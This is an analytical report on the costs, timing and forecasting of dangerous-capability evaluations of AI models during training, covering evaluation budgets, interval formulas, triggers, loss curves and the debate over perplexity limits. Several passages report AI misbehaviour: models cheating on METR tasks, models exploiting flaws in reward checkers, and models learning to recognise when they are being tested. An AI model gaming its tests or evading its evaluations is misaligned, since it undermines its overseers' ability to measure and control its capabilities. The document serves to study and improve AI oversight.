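Tests of AI research ability cost more. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), long research and engineering tasks cost an average of $89.90 each with Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with the cheapest models. The first two had similar scores, but a developer has to pay whatever its own model costs to run. PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). In one scientific study, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein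 design*, the models could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on H100s, a common AI chip, which would cost about $31,000 at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour.

Ordinary agent benchmarks are cheaper, but repeating them gets expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. A single pass over the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that dozens of passes in one development cycle make frequent testing too expensive for many people. The result of a single pass may also be misleading. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on single runs but only 25% when it had to succeed on eight runs in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the cost of one public leaderboard, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, from $40,000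 to about $320,000.

Researchers can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best published saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5. A short set of questions is therefore cheap enough to run at every checkpoint, but a thorough agent test isn't. Even simple benchmarks can become expensive when run on many checkpoints. The Pythia project released 2,464 checkpoints of small models for research, and according to a study that Hugging Face cites, evaluating checkpoints on that scale can cost more than pretraining the models.

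### Elicitation, expert time and human trials

Newer models make better use of long attempts, so good elicitation costs more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as benchmarks usually allow. Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. A test with the same small budget every year will therefore understate progress.

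In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more compute. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a danger threshold. The pattern may not hold outside hacking, and AISI cites METR results suggesting that some software tasks behave differently.

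The rest of elicitation is engineering work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of task a model can complete. METR first tries different tools and prompts on a small set of practice tasks, then launches about 1,000 runs, six for each task in a larger set. In theory the runs take a day, but software breaks, some tasks turn out to have faults, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks and covers only software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

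The Decoder reports that METR has priced expert machine-learning work at $150 an hour, or about $24,000 a month for one person. A biology evaluation needs more kinds of experts. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming, two trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests.

Of the parts of an evaluation with a published price, laboratory trials cost the most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites. Participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use frontier models. The researchers paid participants by the hour, and the staff who assessed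 the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9m, or about $12,400 per participant, and that setting it up took four people more than a year. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Good biology benchmarks are also expensive to build, at an estimated $0.4m for one leading test and $2.9m for another, and models often beat such tests within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a second model once the participants are in place is fairly easy. When choosing how often to evaluate, a developer should count only the cost of each further evaluation, not what it has already spent on designing tasks and getting ethical approval.

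The table gives one illustrative budget for a recurring evaluation. The prices come from the figures above, but the quantities are assumptions.

| Part of the evaluation | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 1,000 runs at $90 | $90,000 |
| Expert testing and review | Six people for four weeks at $150 an hour | $144,000 |
| Elicitation | Two engineers for four weeks, and $18,000 of computing | $66,000 |
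| Human study | 16 participants at $12,400 | about $200,000 |
| Total | | about $500,000 |

A trial with sixteen participants would detect only a very large effect. A developer would pay several times the total for an evaluation with a trial as large as Hong and colleagues', and about $300,000 for one without human studies.

### Delay

The budget leaves out the cost of pausing training. Leaving 1,024 H100s, about the size of Olmo 3's cluster, idle during a two-week evaluation would waste about $0.86m at $2.50 per chip-hour, which is more than the evaluation itself costs. On a cluster a hundred times larger, the loss would be $86m. Developers can reduce it by giving the chips other work, but this cost is why they prefer to evaluate a saved checkpoint while training continues.

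Evaluations may also get slower. According to The Information, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel in July 2026 that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, so evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. Human trials are already too slow for typical release schedules. METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while its trial was running. It proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests developers run on each model. METR limits the proposal to releases a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts.

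### The price of a cheap signal

A linear probe needs only the activations from one forward pass, in which the model reads a text without writing an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, at $5 per million tokens read. At that retail price, reading 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each costs $2.50, and the probe's arithmetic adds almost nothing to that cost. A developer could repeat the measurement at 1,000 checkpoints for $2,500, or half a percent of the cost of the illustrative full evaluation.

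Building the probe takes more work than using it. The probe in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) cut a checkpoint test from about an hour to about three minutes, but building it required collecting and scoring the model's full answers to thousands of training questions. For a dangerous capability, some of the probe's training labels would have to come from full evaluations.

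### The best fixed interval

Suppose a developer has no trigger and runs a full evaluation every T months at a cost of c. It then spends c/T a month. Suppose also that its models cross danger thresholds at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and that each month in which a crossing goes unnoticed adds expected harm h. A crossing is equally likely to come at any point between two evaluations, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average and adds harm of hT/2. With λ crossings a month, the total is

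cost per month = c/T + λhT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The slope of the total, −c/T² + λh/2, is zero at the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(λh)).

At that point the two terms are equal and the total is √(2cλh).

For example, if c = $0.5m, λ = 0.1 a month and h = $2m a month, then T = √(1/0.2) = √5, or about 2.2 months, and the total is $0.447m a month. Half of that, or about $2.7m a year, pays for evaluations. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, similarly puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

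The crossing rate is a guess based on some evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) named three categories of dangerous capability to track. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating its new models as "High" in two of them, biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If both crossings came after the framework's publication, that is two in about 15 months, or 0.13 a month. But two events are little evidence for a rate, and OpenAI can treat a model as High out of caution.

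The harm h is an average that includes many months in which nothing bad happens. For example, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $240bn averages out to $24m a year, or $2m a month.

An interval twice or half the best length raises the total by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, an interval that wrong would require a fourfold error in c, λ or h, so even a rough estimate of each input is useful. The formula can also set the interval for a trial separately from the rest of the evaluation. With c = $1.9m and the other inputs unchanged, the best interval is 4.4 months, not far from METR's six.

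### Where the formula is too simple

Crossings are probably more frequent in stages that target particular abilities, such as mid-training and RL. If λ were four times higher in such a stage, the best interval would fall to 1.1 months, still far longer than Olmo 3's day and a half of mid-training. The developer could test at the end of the stage, but it would need a signal measured at every checkpoint to detect a crossing as it happens.

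The formula also assumes every evaluation is correct, but real ones can be badly wrong. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. According to an eWeek report (2026), the estimate was that the model could manage tasks that take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts the test.

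Expensive evaluations can fail in the same way. Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that 18.8% of people with only the internet would complete the core tasks, compared with 40.4% of those with models. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, respectively. The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

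If each evaluation catches a crossed threshold with probability s, independently of the others, the average unnoticed time rises from T/2 to T(2 − s)/(2s). At s = 0.8 that is 0.75T, the best interval shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8 months, and the monthly cost rises to $0.548m. In practice, misses won't be independent. If the evaluators lack the right tools to bring out an ability, they'll miss it every time, so testing more often won't help.

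If an evaluation's results arrive D months after the checkpoint, each crossing goes unnoticed for D months longer, which adds λhD to the monthly cost however often the developer tests. With a one-month evaluation and the same inputs, that is $0.2m a month. A developer can reduce this cost by evaluating faster, or by using a signal with enough lead time to start the evaluation before the crossing.

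Finally, detecting a dangerous capability stops the harm only if the developer can respond at once. METR notes that recent filters against weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, and it urges companies to have safeguards ready before an evaluation shows they need them. Until those safeguards are ready, the model may be as dangerous after detection as before.

### What a trigger saves

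Now add a trigger that catches a share r of crossings as they happen. The scheduled evaluations are now the backstop, and they only have to find the remaining 1 − r, so the best interval becomes

T = √(2c/(λh(1 − r))).

At r = 0.9, the interval between scheduled evaluations lengthens from 2.2 to 7.1 months. Scheduled evaluations and missed crossings together cost $0.141m a month. Each crossing the trigger catches also leads to an evaluation, which adds λrc, or $0.045m a month. The total is $0.186m a month, against $0.447m without the trigger.

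The difference, $0.261m, is what the developer can afford to spend on false alarms. Each false alarm costs $0.5m, so the developer breaks even at about 0.52 a month, or roughly one every two months. There are only 0.09 true alarms a month, so the trigger, whose signal costs a few dollars to read, would still save money even if 85% of its alarms were false.

Pausing training during evaluations makes the acceptable false-alarm rate much lower. If every alarm also idles a cluster of 1,024 H100s for two weeks, each alarm costs $1.36m, and the trigger is worth using only if it produces fewer than about 0.13 false alarms a month. A developer that expects frequent false alarms should let training continue during the evaluation, unless the signal is strong enough to justify pausing.

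These savings depend on r, which is easy to overestimate. Suppose a developer believes that its trigger catches 90% of crossings and stretches the interval to 7.1 months, but the trigger really catches half. The backstop then has to catch five times as many crossings as expected, and the total cost is $0.449m a month before any false alarms. That is slightly more than the developer would have spent with no trigger and an evaluation every 2.2 months.

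| Policy | Interval | Scheduled evaluations | Undetected harm | Evaluations after true alarms | Total before false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.2 months | $0.224m | $0.224m | none | $0.447m |
| Trigger catches 90%, as believed | 7.1 months | $0.071m | $0.071m | $0.045m | $0.186m |
| Trigger catches 50%, developer believes 90% | 7.1 months | $0.071m | $0.354m | $0.025m | $0.449m |
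| Trigger catches 50%, as believed | 3.2 months | $0.158m | $0.158m | $0.025m | $0.341m |

In the last row, a developer who knows the trigger is mediocre still saves about $106,000 a month, and would break even if the trigger raised about 0.21 false alarms a month.

Underrating a trigger does less damage than overrating it. A developer whose trigger catches 90% of crossings, but who plans for 50% and evaluates every 3.2 months, pays $0.048m a month more than it needs to. Planning for 90% when the trigger catches only 50% costs an extra $0.108m a month, because undetected harm rises by about $0.20m while spending on scheduled evaluations falls by only about $0.09m. It's therefore better to plan with a cautious estimate of r and lengthen the interval later. False alarms also reduce the benefit of a trigger. With one false alarm every five months, a trigger with a 7.1-month backstop has to catch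 about 66% of crossings just to match the plain schedule.

### When nobody knows the harm

The obvious objection is that no one can reliably estimate h, the harm from an undetected month, which could range from nothing to a pandemic. The best available evidence covers only parts of the question. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five, they would associate that result with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. To calculate h from this, a developer would still need to know the original chance of an outbreak, the harm an outbreak would cause, and how much its own model contributed to the risk.

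But a developer that picks an interval has put a value on h whether it meant to or not. Turning the formula around gives the harm at which a chosen interval would be the best one:

h = 2c/(λT²).

With c = $0.5m and λ = 0.1, testing every six months implies that each month a crossing goes undetected costs about $0.28m. Testing every three months implies $1.11m. People who can't estimate this monthly cost, h, may still be able to judge whether $0.28m is too low for a month in which thieves could steal a model that helps amateurs make weapons. If it seems far too low, either the interval is too long or the developer has to argue that crossings are much rarer than one every ten months.

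The value of h changes at release. During training, the danger comes mainly from thieves, employees and the model itself. Internal models often have access to code, training systems and security controls, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters, so h can be large even before release. Release exposes the model to everyone. If that multiplied h by 100, the best interval would be one-tenth as long, which supports requiring a full evaluation before release regardless of the trigger.

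The developer bears all of c, but most of h falls on the public. A company that counted only 1% of the harm would choose an interval ten times too long, about 22 months instead of 2.2. This is a good reason for outsiders to set the longest permitted interval, as some of the rules on risk reports already loosely do.

Adding a trigger raises the harm that a given interval implies. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, combines a trigger with a fixed interval. Scores on low-cost benchmarks trigger the full evaluation process, which the company then repeats at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If the trigger catches a share r of crossings, the implied harm is 2c/(λ(1 − r)T²). At r = 0.9, a six-month interval is the right choice if an undetected month costs $2.8m, ten times the figure without a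 trigger. A developer can justify its interval this way only if it has measured r, for instance by replaying the trigger on past training runs in which it knows when the capabilities appeared.

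## Forecasting from training loss and smaller models

The signals that take the least extra effort come from work the developer is already doing: the loss curve of the current run, tests on smaller models, and the rewards a model earns during RL. They can show roughly when to expect a capability, though not the exact date, and that is enough to decide when to test more often. Pretraining loss is of very little use for predicting what RL will add.

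### How a smooth loss curve can hide an abrupt change

Training loss is an average over all tokens, and very few of them depend on any one ability. For example, one token in 100,000 might be predictable only to a model that can do a certain kind of calculation. If the model suddenly learns to do it, the probability it gives those tokens might jump from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens would fall by 4.5, but the total loss would fall by only 0.000045, which is too small to notice on a chart.

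Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that smooth loss curves are the sum of many such jumps, each from a separate skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to find the jumps inside a smooth curve without choosing the skills in advance. If they are right, total loss is a poor indicator of any particular capability, even though it contains information about that capability.

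All-or-nothing scoring adds to the effect. If a task takes k steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability about p^k. With 20 steps, a modest improvement at each step makes a large difference to the chance of completing the task. The table treats each step as a single token.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of completing all 20 | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
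|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12.2% | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 35.8% | 17.9 |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a fifth from the first row to the last, while the completion rate rises 31-fold. A developer who gave the weakest model 50 attempts would see no successes 56% of the time, and might conclude that the model can't do the task.

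This suggests that the loss on correct solutions to a set of relevant tasks is a better signal than total loss or the completion rate. The developer can write out the solutions and measure the loss on them alone, which takes one forward pass per solution. This loss falls steadily from the first row of the table to the last.

The formula p^k assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally hard. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than p^k. If one step is very hard, the completion rate can be much lower than p^k calculated from the average success rate. For example, if 19 steps each have a 0.99 chance of success and one has a 0.01 chance, the average is 0.94, and 0.94^20 is about 29%. The true completion rate is 0.99^19 × 0.01, or 0.8%. The developer should therefore record the loss at each step separately and watch the steps where it is highest.

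### Whether emergence is an artefact of the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of scoring method explains most reported cases of emergence. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on arithmetic. The larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when only completely correct answers got credit, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by the number of wrong digits. In BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image models seem to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough metric.

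The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tracked the probability that small language models gave to the correct next token on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, but it stayed close to zero for much of training and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

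Some of that jump could still come from the choice of scale. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the change is barely visible on a linear chart, yet it cuts the loss on that token by 4.6 nats. A developer who plotted the log probability might notice the ability developing before the jump.

The same paper's experiments on artificial tasks are harder to explain away because the loss itself changed abruptly. In one, the researchers trained a small model to read 16 bits and produce 16 more, each of which depended on three input bits that the model had to identify. Its loss stayed on long plateaus and dropped sharply each time it worked out the inputs for another output bit. In another task, lengthening the sequence made the plateau longer, although the rule was the same. With the longest sequences, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned immediately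 when the researchers nudged it to look in the right place. During that plateau, the loss alone would not have shown whether a model was about to succeed or was stuck.

So Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many abilities, which improve gradually behind a harsh score, but others do arrive in a jump. Both can happen in the same task. In the 20-step task with one very hard step, learning that step abruptly would raise the completion rate from 0.8% to 82%. Dangerous tasks such as multi-stage hacking have many steps, and nobody knows in advance whether the hardest ones will improve gradually. The evidence for true jumps comes from very simple abilities in very small models, so it shows that jumps are possible but doesn't show that they are common in the capabilities developers fear.

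### Forecasting a score from loss

Before a run begins, a developer can use smaller models to forecast how the finished one will do on a benchmark. The usual method has four steps:

1. Train a series of small models with different amounts of compute, and measure each one's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark.
2. Fit a curve of loss against compute, and extend it to the compute planned for the large model.
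3. Fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, of benchmark score against loss.
4. Read off the score that corresponds to the forecast loss.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the approach well known. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a coding test from models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute.

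*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests the method more fully. The small models used 1% as much compute as the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the real scores. Forecasts for four others were off by 6.9 points on average, often because the scores were noisy.

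These successes may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time. They also found that small changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

The third step is the weakest for dangerous capabilities. Researchers can fit an S-shaped curve well only if some of the small models are already on its slope. If all of them score at chance, the data are equally consistent with a rise just beyond the largest of them and a rise a thousand times further on. This is usually the case for a capability that no model has yet shown, and researchers have tried two ways around it.

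### Forecasting when every small model fails

One way to forecast a capability is to measure success rates too low for a normal test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lets a model attempt each problem until it succeeds, then uses the number of attempts to estimate its success rate. A model that scores zero on an ordinary benchmark might succeed once in 10,000 tries.

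They found that the success rate q often followed a regular curve as the number of weights N grew:

−ln q = c·N^(−α).

Suppose one model succeeds 0.01% of the time and another, four times larger, succeeds 0.1% of the time. Their values of −ln q are 9.21 and 6.91, so the fourfold increase in size multiplied −ln q by 0.75. If the pattern holds, another fourfold increase gives 5.18, or a success rate of 0.56%, and two more fourfold increases give 2.91, or 5.4%. The trend is measurable from the first two models, even though every model except the last would probably get nothing right in a 20-question test.

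Hu and colleagues used this method to forecast the score of a model with 2.4 billion weights on a coding test before training it, and reported a deviation of 0.05%. But on some tasks the success rate grew faster than forecast. For a safety trigger, this error is worse than the reverse, because the capability arrives before the forecast date.

Heavy sampling is affordable only when attempts are short and a program can check them. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, seeing about ten successes takes 100,000 attempts. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 50 million tokens, the limit AISI sets for a single attempt at one of its hacking tasks. If the attempts were agent tasks at $10 each, the same measurement would cost $1m, twice as much as the illustrative full evaluation. For long tasks, the developer would have to sample individual steps instead.

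A very low success rate can also matter in itself, because an attacker who can easily check each attempt, as with some software exploits, doesn't need a model that usually succeeds.

The other way is to fine-tune the small models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started with models that did no better than chance on a task when given only a few examples in the prompt. Training them briefly on the task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more training examples made it appear in weaker models still. The researchers varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to the resulting shift, and extended it back to the case with no fine-tuning to estimate how strong a model would have to be to succeed without it.

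They tested the method on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If a new model used ten times the compute of the previous one, a forecast made from the previous model would cover only the first 40% of the run, as Anthropic's old fourfold interval would. To cover the rest, the developer would have to repeat the exercise on a checkpoint taken between 25% and 40% of the planned compute.

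Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and a developer may not want to compile thousands of worked examples of weapon design. The developer could fine-tune on a harmless task of similar difficulty, but the forecast would then be for that task rather than for weapon design.

| Method | What the developer measures | Result in the original study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, then score (Bhagia and colleagues) | Loss and scores of small models | Within 2 points on four benchmarks, off by 6.9 on average on four others | Some small models must already beat chance |
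| Heavy sampling (Hu and colleagues) | Very low success rates | 0.05% deviation on a coding test | Expensive for long tasks, and some abilities speed up |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | How far task training brings the ability forward | Correct up to 4x compute in some cases | Short range, and it needs training examples |

All three studies are from 2024 or earlier, and the largest model whose performance they forecast was tiny by current standards. Work from 2026 describes a problem that better curve-fitting can't solve.

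### The same ability at different times

A number called a seed determines the random weights a model starts training with. Two runs that differ only in their seed end up with almost the same loss, but not necessarily the same abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on many tasks, models of the same size split into two groups, one that solved the task reliably and one that failed entirely. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group.

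Baherwani and colleagues studied when the split happens in the Pythia models, which come with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. They counted an ability as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

Models of the same size trained with different seeds learned the repetition task at widely different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models learned earlier on average. The same trends appeared in pattern completion and in working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

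The jump was very quick. For most of the run, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of training, which would be about seven and a half hours in a run as long as Olmo 3's pretraining. These were elementary abilities, and the researchers leave open whether larger models acquire sophisticated ones in the same way. If they do, a weekly test would be unlikely to catch the change in progress.

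If ten models are trained from different random seeds, and three can do a task perfectly while seven can't do it at all, the average score is 30%, although no model scores near 30%. A smooth curve fitted to such averages predicts the chance that the next run will have the ability. A developer would be wrong to read a 30% forecast as partial skill, safely below a threshold of 50%. Most developers also train their largest model only once, so they get a single draw from this distribution.

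### From a forecast to a testing window

A developer should therefore use a forecast to choose a period for denser testing. The width of that period depends on the forecast's error, and a small error in loss can produce a large error in timing. Suppose the loss curve is L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), with α = 0.05, and smaller models acquired an ability at a loss that the large run is forecast to reach on day 20. If the large run could acquire the ability at a loss 2% higher or lower, measured in the part above E, the compute needed could be anything from 0.67 to 1.5 times the forecast. If compute accumulates steadily, the ability could appear at any time from about day 13 to day 30.

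Variation between seeds widens the forecast window further. If a new run differs from ten earlier ones only in its seed, it has a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of acquiring the ability sooner than all ten. Usually the new model is also larger, and larger models tend to learn earlier. The developer should therefore start the window some way before the point at which the earliest small run acquired the ability.

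Under the cost formula from the previous section, even a fairly confident forecast justifies only about one full evaluation during the 17-day window. If the forecast gives a 50% chance of a crossing in that window, the crossing rate is about 0.9 a month, compared with the 0.1 assumed before. With the same costs, the best interval between full evaluations falls from 2.2 months to about 22 days, which is still longer than the window. More frequent testing has to rely on measurements that cost almost nothing, such as the loss on worked solutions, success rates on short tasks, and quick benchmarks, taken at every checkpoint.

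An evaluation's timing matters as much as its cost. A two-week evaluation that starts when the window opens on day 13 won't produce results until day 27, and those results will describe the model as it was on day 13. If one of the quick measurements jumps on day 18, the developer should test the day-18 checkpoint without waiting for the first evaluation to finish.

The developer should also stay alert after the window closes, because an ability that hasn't appeared by day 30 may be late, as it was in some of the Pythia runs. If anything, the developer now has reason to trust the forecast less.

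### What loss misses during reinforcement learning

These forecasts all cover pretraining. During RL, a model can become far better at solving problems without getting any better at predicting ordinary web pages, so measuring the loss again after RL wouldn't show the improvement. The loss developers publish is also normally measured before RL starts.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much recent progress occurred without a reduction in pretraining loss. He measured the loss of the pretrained models underlying 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a formula that predicted each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from that loss and the model's release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At equal loss, scores rose by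 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress happened without any change in loss.

The result changed little whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. But the sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The figure is also an average over many developers and releases, and a single company can move much faster when it puts a lot of compute into RL.

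Rewards are the natural replacement for loss at this stage. On tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, the average reward is often just the pass rate, and training computes it anyway. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that it can be predictable. They described the pass rate R on held-out problems as an S-shaped function of RL compute C:

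R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. When the researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, it predicted the next 50,000 well.

Early in training, though, runs that will end far apart can have nearly the same pass rate. Suppose two runs both start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint after 100 units of compute. The second has a ceiling of 45% and reaches its midpoint after 45 units. Their pass rates are 22.4% and 22.5% after 5 units, and both are 24.5% after 10. After 1,000 units, they are 65% and 44%. A developer who forecast from the first 10 units could easily be wrong by 20 points.

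The reward curve can also be misleading because developers keep changing the tasks. Many remove problems once the model solves them reliably and add harder ones, so the average reward might stay around 50% for weeks while the model improves greatly. To avoid this, the developer should set aside a fixed group of tasks, never train on them, and record the pass rate on them at every checkpoint. The group has to be fairly large if small gains matter, because with 200 tasks and a pass rate near 30%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

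Rewards can also rise because the model has learned to exploit a flaw in a task's automatic checker instead of doing the task. A trigger based on reward would then raise a false alarm about capability. The developer should still investigate, because learning to exploit the checker is itself a problem.

Sampling a model many times before RL begins can give some warning of what RL will bring out, because RL can only strengthen behavior that occasionally succeeds or at least earns partial credit. If a pretrained model solves a kind of problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will almost always fail, but 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes. If RL then raises the rate to 60%, the ability will look new to anyone who sampled too little to see those early successes. Finding no successes is weaker evidence that RL won't produce the ability, because RL on easier problems can build up to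 harder ones.

Even a good reward curve measures progress only on the training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers began using more RL and letting models reason at length. Progress on an index built from WeirdML V2, an unusual machine-learning benchmark, did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent RL hasn't focused on. The gains from RL are evidently uneven, so a developer needs a short benchmark for each dangerous domain. The score on a general benchmark might rise without any change in hacking ability, for example, or stay level despite a large increase in it.

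### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

Despite these gaps, loss became the centre of a debate about AI policy in November 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures and proposed using them to set limits on development. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), the limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

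The argument for forecasting from training loss begins with OpenAI's past models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8. He expects more of them between about 0.70 and 0.68. He also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well there, and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

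The loss has been falling much faster than it used to. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a developer's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, which considers it unlikely.

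This forecast is much vaguer than it sounds. Pachocki admits he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 range, or whether anyone is testing for them. OpenAI also noticed the link between 0.8 and the advances in cybersecurity and mathematics only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale each capability would appear. A falling loss is good evidence that something will change, so it can justify a full evaluation, but evaluators can't use it to decide what to look for.

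OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

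Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it ignores RL, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives another example. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

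Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into RL, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

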